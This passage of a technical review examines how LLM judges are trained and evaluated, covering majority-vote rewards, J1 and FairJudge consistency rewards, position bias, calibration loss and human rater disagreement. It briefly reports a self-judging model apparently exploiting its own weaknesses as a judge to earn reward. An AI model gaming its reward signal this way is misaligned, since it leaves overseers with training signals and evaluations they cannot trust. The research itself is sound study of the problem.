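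The theory was less reliable for predicting outcomes. One confident network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language models. Rewarding the network for giving the two answers equally often didn't preserve accuracy. Its answers were balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

For judges, the obvious shared preference is for the first response. Ding's result suggests that training on majority verdicts could make a judge with a slight bias toward the first response always pick it, though no one seems to have tested this on a judge. Judging each pair in both orders and subtracting should prevent that. It wouldn't remove a shared preference for longer responses, since order doesn't change length, and checking that the judge picks A and B equally often wouldn't reveal that preference.

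### Wrong answers that scatter

Rewarding majority answers can help even when they are often wrong, partly because a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one TTRL run, 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the model samples ten solutions. Two end in 17, one ends in 12, and the other seven end in seven different wrong answers. The most common answer, 17, is used as the label, so the two solutions that reached it are wrongly rewarded and the one correct solution gets 0. The other seven correctly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

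In general, when the majority answer is wrong,

$$\text{share of rewards that are right} = 1 - (\text{share of samples with the majority answer}) - (\text{share with the correct answer})$$

In the TTRL run, this share must have averaged about 87% on the mislabeled problems for the total to reach 92%. The model was so unsure on those problems that few of its samples matched either the wrong label or the correct answer.

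The second reason, which *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out, is that a single training update averages over a whole batch of problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters only if the other wrong labels push in the same direction.

They measured this on five models by comparing the update from majority rewards with the update from correct answers on the same samples. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error (0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones). They then deliberately corrupted the correct rewards in two ways.

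| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine when flipped at random | Cosine when flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Flipping by length meant reversing the reward for the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. Both columns had the same number of errors, but errors that followed a rule ruined the update, while random errors only made it smaller.

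This explains the gains from majority rewards, and also the two unseen problems that He and colleagues' model learned to solve while training only on problems it got wrong. Training on correct answers still worked better in the measurements of training, which cover only about 20 steps on one model. It raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% under majority rewards. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

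### Two verdicts leave no room to scatter

These experiments used maths problems with many possible answers, so what follows about judges is an inference. A judge that picks the better of two responses has only two possible verdicts, so if the majority of its samples pick the wrong response, all the others pick the right one. Every sample with the wrong verdict then gets a reward of 1, and every sample with the right verdict gets 0. The two shares in the formula above add up to 1, and the share of correct rewards is zero.

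A pairwise judge's rewards are only as accurate as its majority verdicts. If the majority verdict is right on 80% of comparisons, the rewards on the other 20% push the judge in exactly the wrong direction. Judges that score from 1 to 9 can spread their answers over more values, though their scores tend to cluster on a few neighbouring ones.

The averaging that Wilson and colleagues describe could still preserve the judge's accuracy. If its mistakes are unrelated, the 20% of updates that are wrong cancel an equal amount of the 80% that are correct, and the judge learns in the right direction at 60% of the normal speed. But judges' mistakes are often related. A judge that prefers longer responses makes the same error on thousands of comparisons, much like the length rule that reversed the update.

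One of Wilson and colleagues' measurements makes this less alarming. They also tried rewards from an ordinary reward model, whose errors were strongly correlated across problems, and the resulting update still had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct one. Shared errors can evidently be fairly harmless when the judge is good enough at the task, and reward models can do well at maths.

Even if training always pushed the judge toward the correct verdict, it would protect only accuracy, not calibration. When the judge starts a comparison at 55% confidence, the majority reward favors moving to 99% over staying at 55%. Confidence therefore has the most room to rise on the verdicts the judge was least sure about.

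Outside checks can help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another experiment, a formal proof checker vetted each majority answer, and models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct answers (35.4% against 35.6% on average for one model). No proof checker exists for tone or harmlessness, so labels for training judges of those qualities would have to come from people.

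### Models that train on their own judgments

None of these experiments trained a judge to lower its own entropy and, judging by Gupta and Joshi's descriptions, neither did any of the 58 studies. The closest evidence comes from models that learn from their own verdicts.

He et al. gave two small Qwen3 base models puzzles that required combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct, and this verdict was the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable, apparently because the model had begun to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge. The verdicts then recovered, and accuracy kept rising to well above what an entropy reward achieved on the same puzzles.

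Judging worked better than certainty here because checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so the verdict adds information that the solution's probability lacks. But the smaller base model learned with one wording of the judging prompt and failed with another. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, going from about 60% to over 80%. The accuracy of the rewards stabilized not far above 50%, and the study didn't measure the judge's calibration.

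In more open-ended tasks, self-rewarding language models write several responses to a prompt, rank them as a judge, and train on the ranking. *CREAM* (2024) found that small models' gains from this loop can fade after a few rounds, and traced the problem to bias that builds up through overconfident preference labels. To reduce this bias, it compares the rankings from successive versions of the model and gives the labels less weight where the rankings disagree. This softens the labels, as helped in Constitutional AI, using disagreement between versions as a proxy for the judge's uncertainty.

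*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It found that a single model often gives conflicting preferences when they are extracted in different ways, and it trains the model to make these preferences both consistent and confident. This improved the model as a judge and as a writer. Of all this work, it comes closest to rewarding a judge for certainty, but when it trains the model to write better responses, it also leaves out pairs on which the preferences conflict. That filter is useful only while some disagreement remains, and training for consistency steadily removes it.

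## J1 and FairJudge: judges rewarded for correct and consistent verdicts

A judge that trains on its own verdicts can reinforce its own mistakes. An alternative is to train it on comparisons with known answers and reward it for choosing correctly. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way to train judges. Known answers make the reward depend on accuracy, but a judge still gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a verdict it had good reason to be sure of.

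### How J1 trains a judge

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 22,000 pairs of responses. They built the pairs so that they knew which response was better without asking human raters. For 17,000 chat prompts, the worse response answered a distorted version of the prompt, and for 5,000 maths problems, it reached the wrong answer.

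J1 and FairJudge use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which reinforces samples with above-average rewards. J1 samples five outputs per prompt, each with written reasoning followed by a verdict.

The main reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward to reduce position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Each batch contains every pair of responses in both orders, and the judge earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the right response both times.

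Training raised the 8B model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%, and the 70B model's from 85.4% to 93.3%. On JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders, the 8B model's score rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, and the 70B model's from 48.6% to 60.0%.

Subtracting a point for wrong verdicts made little consistent difference. It raised the 8B judge's JudgeBench score by 2.9 points and lowered its score on a set of 205 instruction-following comparisons by 6.3. Much of this may be noise, because standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which makes rewards of 1 and −1 identical to rewards of 1 and 0.

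### What the consistency reward changed

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges with the responses in both orders on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs in which one response is right and the other wrong. They reported how often each judge was right in both orders and how often its verdict flipped. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method.

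| 8B judge | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy when it doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no judge training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 54% |
| EvalPlanner | 37.3% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 50% |
| J1, correctness reward | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 62% |
| J1, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 62% |

The consistency reward cut flips by 8.1 points, raising consistently right verdicts by 4.8 points and consistently wrong ones by 3.3. Because the judge's accuracy in a single order didn't improve (59.2% before, 58.4% after, with the responses in their original order), it couldn't be right in both orders more often without also being wrong in both more often. The published figures don't quite add up, perhaps because some outputs had no readable verdict. Calculating from the accuracy in each order gives a larger rise in consistent errors, from 21.5% to 27.3%.

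A judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner flipped less often than either version of J1, but its stable verdicts were no better than chance.

A judge can also avoid flips by scoring each response separately, because there is no order to swap. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 this way, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. The 8B version was right on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. With half credit for ties, its accuracy was 58.5%, almost exactly the single-order accuracy of the judge trained with the consistency reward. The 53.8% is much higher than that judge's 43.9% because separate scoring replaced flips with settled verdicts, some right and some wrong.

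Meta's main published scores for the 8B judge match the version without the consistency reward, so that reward was apparently a side experiment.

### Why hedging doesn't pay

Suppose that, in a certain kind of close comparison, the evidence available to the judge gives response A a 60% chance of being better. Write $p$ for this probability and $q$ for the share of runs in which the judge picks A. Its expected correctness reward is

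$$R_{\text{correct}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being correct and the judge picks A in 60% of its runs, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always picks A, its average reward rises to 0.60.

The consistency reward requires two correct verdicts. If the judge samples them independently, its expected reward is

$$R_{\text{consistent}} = pq^2 + (1-p)(1-q)^2$$

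| Behaviour | Correctness reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A in 60% of runs | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Always picks A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always picks whichever response comes first | 0.50 | 0 |

The consistency reward raises the penalty for hedging from 0.08 to 0.32. It is meant to discourage judges from always picking the first response, and it raises that penalty even more, from 0.10 to 0.60. But it can't distinguish between judges that flip their verdicts because of position bias and those that flip because the case is close.

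The consistency reward can also reinforce a mistake. When $p$ is 0.6, the correctness reward pushes the judge toward A wherever it starts, but the slope of the consistency reward is $2(q - 0.4)$, which is negative if the judge picks A in less than 40% of its runs. A judge that starts at 30% therefore gets a higher reward by picking B more often, and can end up always picking B for a reward of 0.40.

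GRPO's rescaling changes the size of these pushes, so the consistency reward doesn't make hedging disappear four times as fast. The calculation also covers only the judge's choice of verdict. A judge that always picks A, which is the most accurate policy, could still state a confidence of 60%. But neither reward encourages it to do so, and its agreement across runs would be 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes a similar point about models answering questions, and both it and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reward accurate confidence.

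### What a flip tells you

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that averaging more runs doesn't remove the error from position bias, because a preference for the first response can skew the majority verdict. It also found that judges agreed with themselves across repeated runs 86% of the time but with each other only 76% of the time, so a judge can be repeatable and still give a verdict that another judge would reject.

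However, a flip is also a warning that the verdict is unreliable. When a verdict flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a judge that sees only one order is right on half of these pairs on average. An organisation can find these pairs without labels by running the judge once in each order.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this to measure confidence by averaging the judge's probability for the same response across both orders. If the judge gives the response 95% when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%, so a verdict that looked nearly certain in one order is close to a guess. If both probabilities are 95%, the confidence stays at 95%.

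On three sets of human preferences, this average generally had a higher AUROC and a lower calibration error than the judge's probability from a single order. It also beat checking whether the two verdicts agreed, for every judge and dataset in the main comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability from a single order had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.73, while stated confidence was at chance (0.48 to 0.50).

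Averaging only works if the judge still gives different probabilities in the two orders when it is unsure. If training makes it give 99% in both, the average is 99% too. The J1 figures suggest that agreement between orders is still informative under the consistency reward, since verdicts that were the same in both orders were right about 62% of the time with or without it. But the reward does make the judge give the same verdict in both orders on some doubtful pairs, so those pairs look safe.

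Other methods may recover the warning. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a linear probe on a judge's hidden states to predict from a single order whether the verdict would flip, and the probe still worked on a second dataset without retraining. The study didn't use a consistency reward, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work on a judge trained with one.

Inconsistent verdicts don't always reflect real uncertainty. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policies that four judges had to apply. Between 53% and 72% of the changed verdicts involved ambiguous cases or only nearly equivalent wording, but 18% to 43% involved clear cases with equivalent wording. In one example, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge gave what seems to be the wrong verdict, unsafe, in all four runs. It changed its verdict to safe when an irrelevant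 exception was moved to the start of the policy.

### FairJudge's version of consistency

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a judge consistent across formats. A judge may score one response 8 and another 6, then call them a tie when it compares them directly. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate example judgments, then to prefer judgments unaffected by details such as order and length. Finally, they trained it using GRPO with what they call a consistency reward.

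The final model agreed with human labels on 76.8% of the comparisons in the PandaLM test set, up from 69.6% for the original model. Without the GRPO stage, it reached 74.5%. On a benchmark built from the same source as the training data, agreement between the model's scores and its comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still conflicted more than a third of the time.

The reward compares each verdict with reference scores, not with the judge's other verdicts as its name suggests. When the judge compares responses directly, it receives 2 if its verdict matches the reference scores and 0 otherwise. When it scores a single response, it receives 2 minus the distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. Its verdicts in the two formats should come to agree because it learns both from the same reference scores.

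This still discourages hedging. Suppose a judge thinks a response is equally likely to deserve a 4 or an 8. Answering 4 or 8 earns an average reward of 1, while answering 6 earns nothing because it is two points away from both. FairJudge allows ties, but rewards a tie verdict only when the reference scores are equal. If a judge thinks each response has a 45% chance of winning, with a 10% chance of a tie, it earns more on average by naming a winner.

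### What happened to calibration

Neither *J1* nor *FairJudge* measured calibration, but Radharapu and colleagues, including Whitehouse, later tested J1 judges alongside the same models without judge training. They found similar calibration overall, but large differences between models. The table gives each figure before and after judge training.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
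| ECE of agreement across runs, human preferences | 0.155 → 0.311 | 0.226 → 0.200 | 0.083 → 0.071 |
| ECE of agreement across runs, PPE Correctness | 0.170 → 0.260 | 0.208 → 0.144 | 0.145 → 0.130 |
| ECE of agreement across runs, RewardBench | 0.071 → 0.078 | 0.052 → 0.033 | 0.035 → 0.251 |
| AUROC of token probabilities, JudgeBench | 0.47 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.64 |
| AUROC of stated confidence, JudgeBench | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

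The 8B judge's results fit the hedging calculation well. Adding its calibration error to its accuracy on human preferences suggests that average agreement across its runs rose from roughly 72% to 91%, while accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. The 70B model's agreement was already almost 90% before training, so it had less room to become more decisive. For all three models, stated confidence, which the reward ignores, stayed about as well calibrated on human preferences as it was before training.

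Discrimination mostly stayed steady or improved. This is the best evidence that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't necessarily destroy a judge's usable uncertainty, although several of the AUROCs were still close to chance. If the judges Radharapu and colleagues tested came from Meta's main recipe, the result probably isn't evidence about the effect of the consistency reward.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes another judge, trained with GRPO, whose sampled verdicts all chose the same side in 78% of groups. In those groups, a correctness reward is the same for every sample, so it provides no training signal. The developers therefore also rewarded scores close to the reference scores. They call this "calibration", but it concerns the scores given to responses, not the judge's confidence in its verdict.

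Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in content moderation, which is close to judging because a model has to label a prompt safe or unsafe. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, they trained three Qwen3 models on 500 labelled prompts. They compared supervised training, which directly raises the probability of the correct label, with GRPO that rewarded only correctness.

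| Model | Accuracy, supervised | ECE, supervised | Accuracy, correctness reward | ECE, correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 83.7% | 0.035 | 87.8% | 0.122 |
| 4B | 87.5% | 0.053 | 89.0% | 0.110 |
| 8B | 88.1% | 0.039 | 88.8% | 0.107 |

The correctness reward gave higher accuracy but worse calibration. For each of the three models trained with it, accuracy and ECE add up to 99–100%, so the models were almost completely certain of nearly every label. They had been almost as certain before training, when their ECEs were between 0.16 and 0.24. Calibration still improved on its level before training because the models were right more often, though their confidence had not become more informative.

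Yaldiz and colleagues blame the written reasoning, as in Constitutional AI, because the final token only repeats a decision already reached. When they sampled many outputs from the original models, they found no well-calibrated ones for reinforcement learning to favour. The supervised models answered without written reasoning, so some of their advantage in calibration may come from that rather than from how they were trained.

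### Entropy loss on maths problems

If a correctness reward penalises hedging, entropy should fall during training and confidence should rise even on wrong answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, saw both when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

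They then repeated the training with a term that rewarded or penalised entropy. Penalising entropy made the model more overconfident and narrowed the gap further, while rewarding it had the opposite effect. Across four settings, the runs that lost more entropy also had worse calibration.

This is a correlation across a handful of training runs, so it doesn't establish that losing entropy damages calibration. The models were also solving problems rather than judging, and the researchers measured confidence as the average log-probability of all the tokens in a solution, not just those in the final answer.

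But their explanation of the entropy loss should apply to judges too. When a solution earns an above-average reward, training raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of the alternatives. Likely tokens appear most often in the samples, so they gain the most. Below-average rewards tend to have the opposite effect. Training only on tokens with above-average or neutral rewards left an entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.88 for training only on tokens with below-average or neutral rewards. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

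So a model can become more accurate without becoming so certain. Jin and colleagues also rewarded entropy only when it fell below its level before training. Accuracy averaged 45.4% and entropy was 0.31, compared with 45.0% and 0.02 for a similar run of ordinary GRPO.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that an entropy bonus worked less well for J1. It made the judge's reasoning longer and more repetitive, and lowered its RewardBench score from 85.7% to 84.1%. The type of bonus may matter. Jin and colleagues note that a fixed bonus is hard to set because entropy rises quickly if the bonus is too large. Their adjustable bonus switches off once entropy is high enough, but no one seems to have tried it on a judge.

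Hong and colleagues also worry about entropy loss, in their case because it narrows the range of criteria a judge considers. Their alternative uses the short explanations that human raters give for their preferences. A copy of the judge sees the explanation, and the judge learns to match that copy's predictions token by token. This method beat a correctness-only reward by 2 to 9 points on subjective categories.

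### TrustJudge: more consistency without training

A judge can also become more consistent without any pressure on its confidence. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves the judge unchanged and makes better use of its probabilities.

TrustJudge measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons, for example when it gave X a higher score but preferred Y. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this happened on 23.3% of pairs. The paper's method has the judge score out of 100 instead of 5 and takes the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, which reduced the conflicts to 14.9%. Most of the improvement comes from the averaging, since an existing method that averages scores on the 5-point scale reached 15.8%.

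For direct comparisons, TrustJudge adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders of the responses and picks the outcome with the highest total. The share of five-response sets with contradictory preferences, such as X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with the reference labels rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.6%.

Some of this consistency comes from having fewer ties. The study counts a conflict when two responses have the same score but the judge prefers one of them, and finer scores rarely tie. In the comparisons, the older method recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the responses, while TrustJudge usually names a winner. Its final verdicts can therefore hide doubt too, but the probabilities behind them are still available, so a user can treat small gaps as ties or send those cases to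 a person. The study measured consistency and accuracy, not calibration, so it is still unknown how well those gaps match the real chance of error.

TrustJudge needs a judge whose probabilities are spread out, and a judge trained to be decisive may have little spread left. J1 kept some of it. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores for each response, the 70B judge that scores responses separately rose from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness. Breaking ties at random would have raised it to about 72%, so the remaining 3 points came from variation between runs, which a single score doesn't capture.

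## Forced-choice labels when human raters disagree

Each of J1's training pairs contained a response that had been made worse on purpose, so the better response was known in advance. Labels for qualities such as harmfulness or helpfulness usually come from people. Several raters each pick one option, and the developer keeps the majority choice as the label. This puts confidence pressure on a judge before anyone has chosen a training method, because the label doesn't show whether the case was close or clear.

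A single rater could often defend more than one answer, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, attributes it to missing context and poorly defined concepts. For example, whether "you absolute idiot" is toxic depends on if a friend or a stranger wrote it, and on how rude a comment has to be to count as toxic.

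### One reply, 100 raters

Suppose 55 of 100 people call a chatbot's reply harmful and the other 45 call it harmless, so the label is "harmful". One AI judge gives "harmful" a probability of 100%, and another gives it 55%.

| Way of scoring | Judge at 100% | Judge at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Top verdict matches the majority | yes | yes |
| Squared error against the majority label | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Squared distance from the human split | 0.2025 | 0 |
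| Expected squared error against one random rater | 0.45 | 0.2475 |

Agreement with the majority can't distinguish the two judges, and squared error against the majority label gives a better score to the one that ignores the split among raters. This squared error, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards accurate beliefs about whatever the label records, which here is the majority's choice. The same formula applied to individual ratings gives a better score to the judge that accounts for the split, so a developer who keeps the raw ratings can reward that judge instead.

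The majority label may depend on who happened to rate the reply. If 55% of all potential raters would call the reply harmful, a random panel of three will vote "harmless" 43% of the time.

### What a forced choice hides

Even the full split leaves something out. In Guerdan and colleagues' model, each rater starts with a response set, meaning all the options that the rater finds reasonable. For the chatbot's reply, the set could be "harmful" alone, "harmless" alone, or both. Inattention or another error may then change the set, and finally the rater has to pick one option from it. If $\theta$ gives the share of raters with each response set, $E$ describes the errors and $F$ describes how raters choose within a set, the shares picking each option are

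$$O = F E \theta$$

Without errors, the share picking "harmful" is $\theta_{\text{harmful}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$, where $f$ is the probability that a rater who accepts both options picks "harmful". Very different groups of raters can produce the same number:

| | Accept only "harmful" | Accept only "harmless" | Accept both | Pick "harmful" | Find "harmful" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
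| Divided raters | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Undecided raters | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 100 |

The 90 undecided raters split evenly when they have to choose. A moderator who removes any reply that at least 70% of people could reasonably call harmful would keep the reply in the first case and remove it in the second. The judge that gives 55% matches the forced choices exactly in both cases.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' response sets (the options each rater considers reasonable) can't be recovered from forced choices alone unless the task is fully specified, meaning it tells raters what to do when several options fit. Recruiting more raters wouldn't solve this, but adding a "maybe" option would, if raters were told to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

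### Choosing the wrong judge

The researchers tested how much this matters on 11 existing rating tasks, including toxicity, the relevance of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. They asked each AI judge to pick one option and, separately, to select every option that could reasonably apply.

The human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the response sets. For toxicity, they assumed that a share $\beta$ of the raters who picked "not toxic" would also have picked "toxic" if allowed to select more than one option. If 40% of raters picked "toxic" and $\beta$ is 0.3, then 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% would have included it. They then measured how often each judge led to the same decision as the human raters, given a cut-off for treating a comment as toxic.

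In an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of eight judges on toxicity by the usual forced-choice measure, and Mistral Small was the second worst. When judges were compared against simulated response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best, and Sonnet's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. The final version tested nine models, and Guerdan and colleagues report a loss of up to 31% from choosing a judge by forced-choice ratings. In an example from the paper's code repository, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. Rankings often changed across the tasks, though not always by as much.

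The rankings change because judges resolve doubtful cases differently when they have to pick one answer. The researchers also estimated $\beta$ for the judges by comparing each judge's answers under the two prompts. $\beta$ was 0.44 for Mistral Small and 0.32 for Sonnet, but only 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge may find a comment as ambiguous as people do and still score lower because it tends to choose "toxic" where they choose "not toxic".

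The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed human $\beta$. In one analysis of the toxicity task, Sonnet really was the best judge when $\beta$ was zero, and Mistral Small overtook it only when $\beta$ reached about 0.3. The researchers consider 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values at least that high, but the judges' values are only indirect evidence about people. The researchers also picked toxicity comments on which raters had disagreed, so the 30% loss probably overstates the problem for an ordinary mix of comments.

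They advise specifying the task fully where possible, and otherwise letting raters select every reasonable option. Mean squared error can then measure the gap between the share of raters who include each option and the share of the judge's runs that include it. An organisation that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and select-all ratings for about 100 items and use them to estimate the missing response sets. It can also try a range of values for $\beta$ and check whether the same judge still ranks first. If neither is practical, they recommend comparing the full distributions of forced choices using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions.

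Asking raters to select every reasonable option may add little work. In simulations, judges selected using one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those selected using three ratings per item on an underspecified one. Raters may even find it easier to select every reasonable option than to pick one when the choice is yes or no, though it could take longer when there are many options.

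### Training a judge to predict the split

Developers can also train AI judges on the disagreement between raters. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to state the probability that a rater would prefer response B to response A. They compared two ways of allocating 50,000 labels.

The supervised version used 5,000 pairs of responses with ten labels each. If seven of the ten labels favoured B, the judge learned to write 0.7. The reinforcement-learning version used 50,000 pairs with one label each. It trained with GRPO, like J1, but the reward depended on the judge's stated probability $p$:

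$$R = 1-(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label favours B and 0 if it favours A. No pair in this version has a visible split, but the reward still favours predicting one. If 55% of raters would prefer B, the expected reward is 0.7525 for stating 55% and only 0.55 for stating 100%. The judge has to work out which kinds of pairs divide raters by seeing how the labels vary across similar pairs.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 other pairs with ten labels each. Below, "error" is the mean squared error between the judge's probability and the share of labels favouring B. "Stable" is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. The untrained judges' confidence comes from their token probabilities.

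| Judge | Error | Agreement with majority | ECE | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 79.6% |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 79.6% |
| Gemma, supervised | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 83.8% |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 89.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 | 65.3% |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 | 64.9% |
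| Qwen, supervised | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 | 82.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 | 90.1% |

Rewarding accurate probabilities also made the judges agree with the majority more often, so on this test representing disagreement accurately did not reduce accuracy. For Gemma, though, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either kind of training. It fits only one number, and it removed about a third of the untrained model's calibration error.

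The verdicts became much more stable even though the reward did not depend on consistency. Some of this improvement probably comes from the training data, which included every pair in both orders with the label reversed. A logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, did worse than the squared one on every measure in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that its large penalties made training unstable.

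They conclude that a labeling budget is better spent on many pairs with one label each than on fewer pairs with ten labels each. That may be right, but the training method also differed between the two conditions, so the advantage could come from reinforcement learning.

A bigger limitation is that these labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people, in both training and testing. The judges learned to predict how one model's personas would split, which may differ from how real people would.

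The researchers tested the judges on PandaLM, where three human experts rated each comparison. The version of Gemma trained with reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. However, this test used only the majority label, so it did not measure whether the judge's probabilities matched the experts' disagreements.

On JudgeBench, whose comparisons have checkable answers, the trained Gemma scored 46.6% and the trained Qwen 44.9%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 44.6%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that training preserved the judges' ability on objective tasks. The scores show that the trained judges were competitive, but without scores for the same two models before training, they don't show whether that ability was preserved.

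### When raters are simply wrong

One objection to training a judge to match human raters is that some of their disagreement is error, which the judge should correct instead of copying. If 30 of 100 raters miss a mistake in a calculation, a judge trained this way would learn to give the calculation a 30% chance of being right, even though it is wrong.

This is a good reason not to use human splits as targets where someone can check the answer, but it is less convincing for a 55–45 split on harmfulness. If a reply is plainly harmful and some raters click at random, about half of those raters will still call it harmful, so 90% of all raters would have to click at random to produce that split. A shared mistake is more plausible, such as half the raters not knowing what a slang term means.

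In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, forced choice affected which judge was chosen more than rater error did, even when raters gave the wrong response set 30% of the time. Human errors often lower every judge's score by a similar amount, which leaves the ranking intact unless the errors favour one judge, for example if careless raters and that judge both overrate long answers. The result applies to choosing between judges, but a judge trained on the same ratings could still learn the errors.

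A moderator can still make a decision when the judge reports the disagreement. The moderator can remove everything above 50%, or send anything close to 50% to a person, but only if the judge reports a figure such as 55%.

Several kinds of evidence could help tell error from real disagreement. One is to give raters the missing context or a clearer definition. If a glossary entry for the slang term turns 55–45 into 95–5, the original split was mostly ignorance, and the judge should learn the new answer. If informed raters stay divided, more information of that kind won't settle the question. (This is close to the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, applied to the raters instead of the judge.)

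Asking the same people again also helps, but forced choices alone can make guessing look like indecision. Divided raters with firm views would all repeat their answers. Raters who guessed, with a 55% chance of saying "harmful", would repeat theirs about half the time. The undecided raters in the earlier table repeat theirs at a similar rate, 55%, because most of them find both options reasonable. Letting people select both options would separate the guessers from the undecided raters, since undecided raters would select both each time while guessers would keep changing their selections.

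Such evidence is useful only if raters feel free to disagree. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* describes how pressure to be consistent makes human judges conform to "an imaginary consensus". According to *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, ratings produced this way only appear highly reliable. Raters face this kind of pressure in one of Guerdan and colleagues' tasks, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The instructions warn that an automatic detector will estimate the rater's accuracy and that low scorers may be disqualified. The forced-choice version then tells anyone who feels uncertain to "just choose the best category".

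## Hidden-state probes: whether an overconfident judge still holds usable uncertainty

Forced-choice labels, written arguments and correctness rewards all push a judge's output toward certainty. The judge's hidden states may still encode its uncertainty, in which case a different way of reading confidence could recover it, or training may have erased it. Which of these is true matters most for a saturated judge, because recalibrating its output can't restore the lost ranking of its verdicts by confidence.

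### How overconfident judges were in 2025

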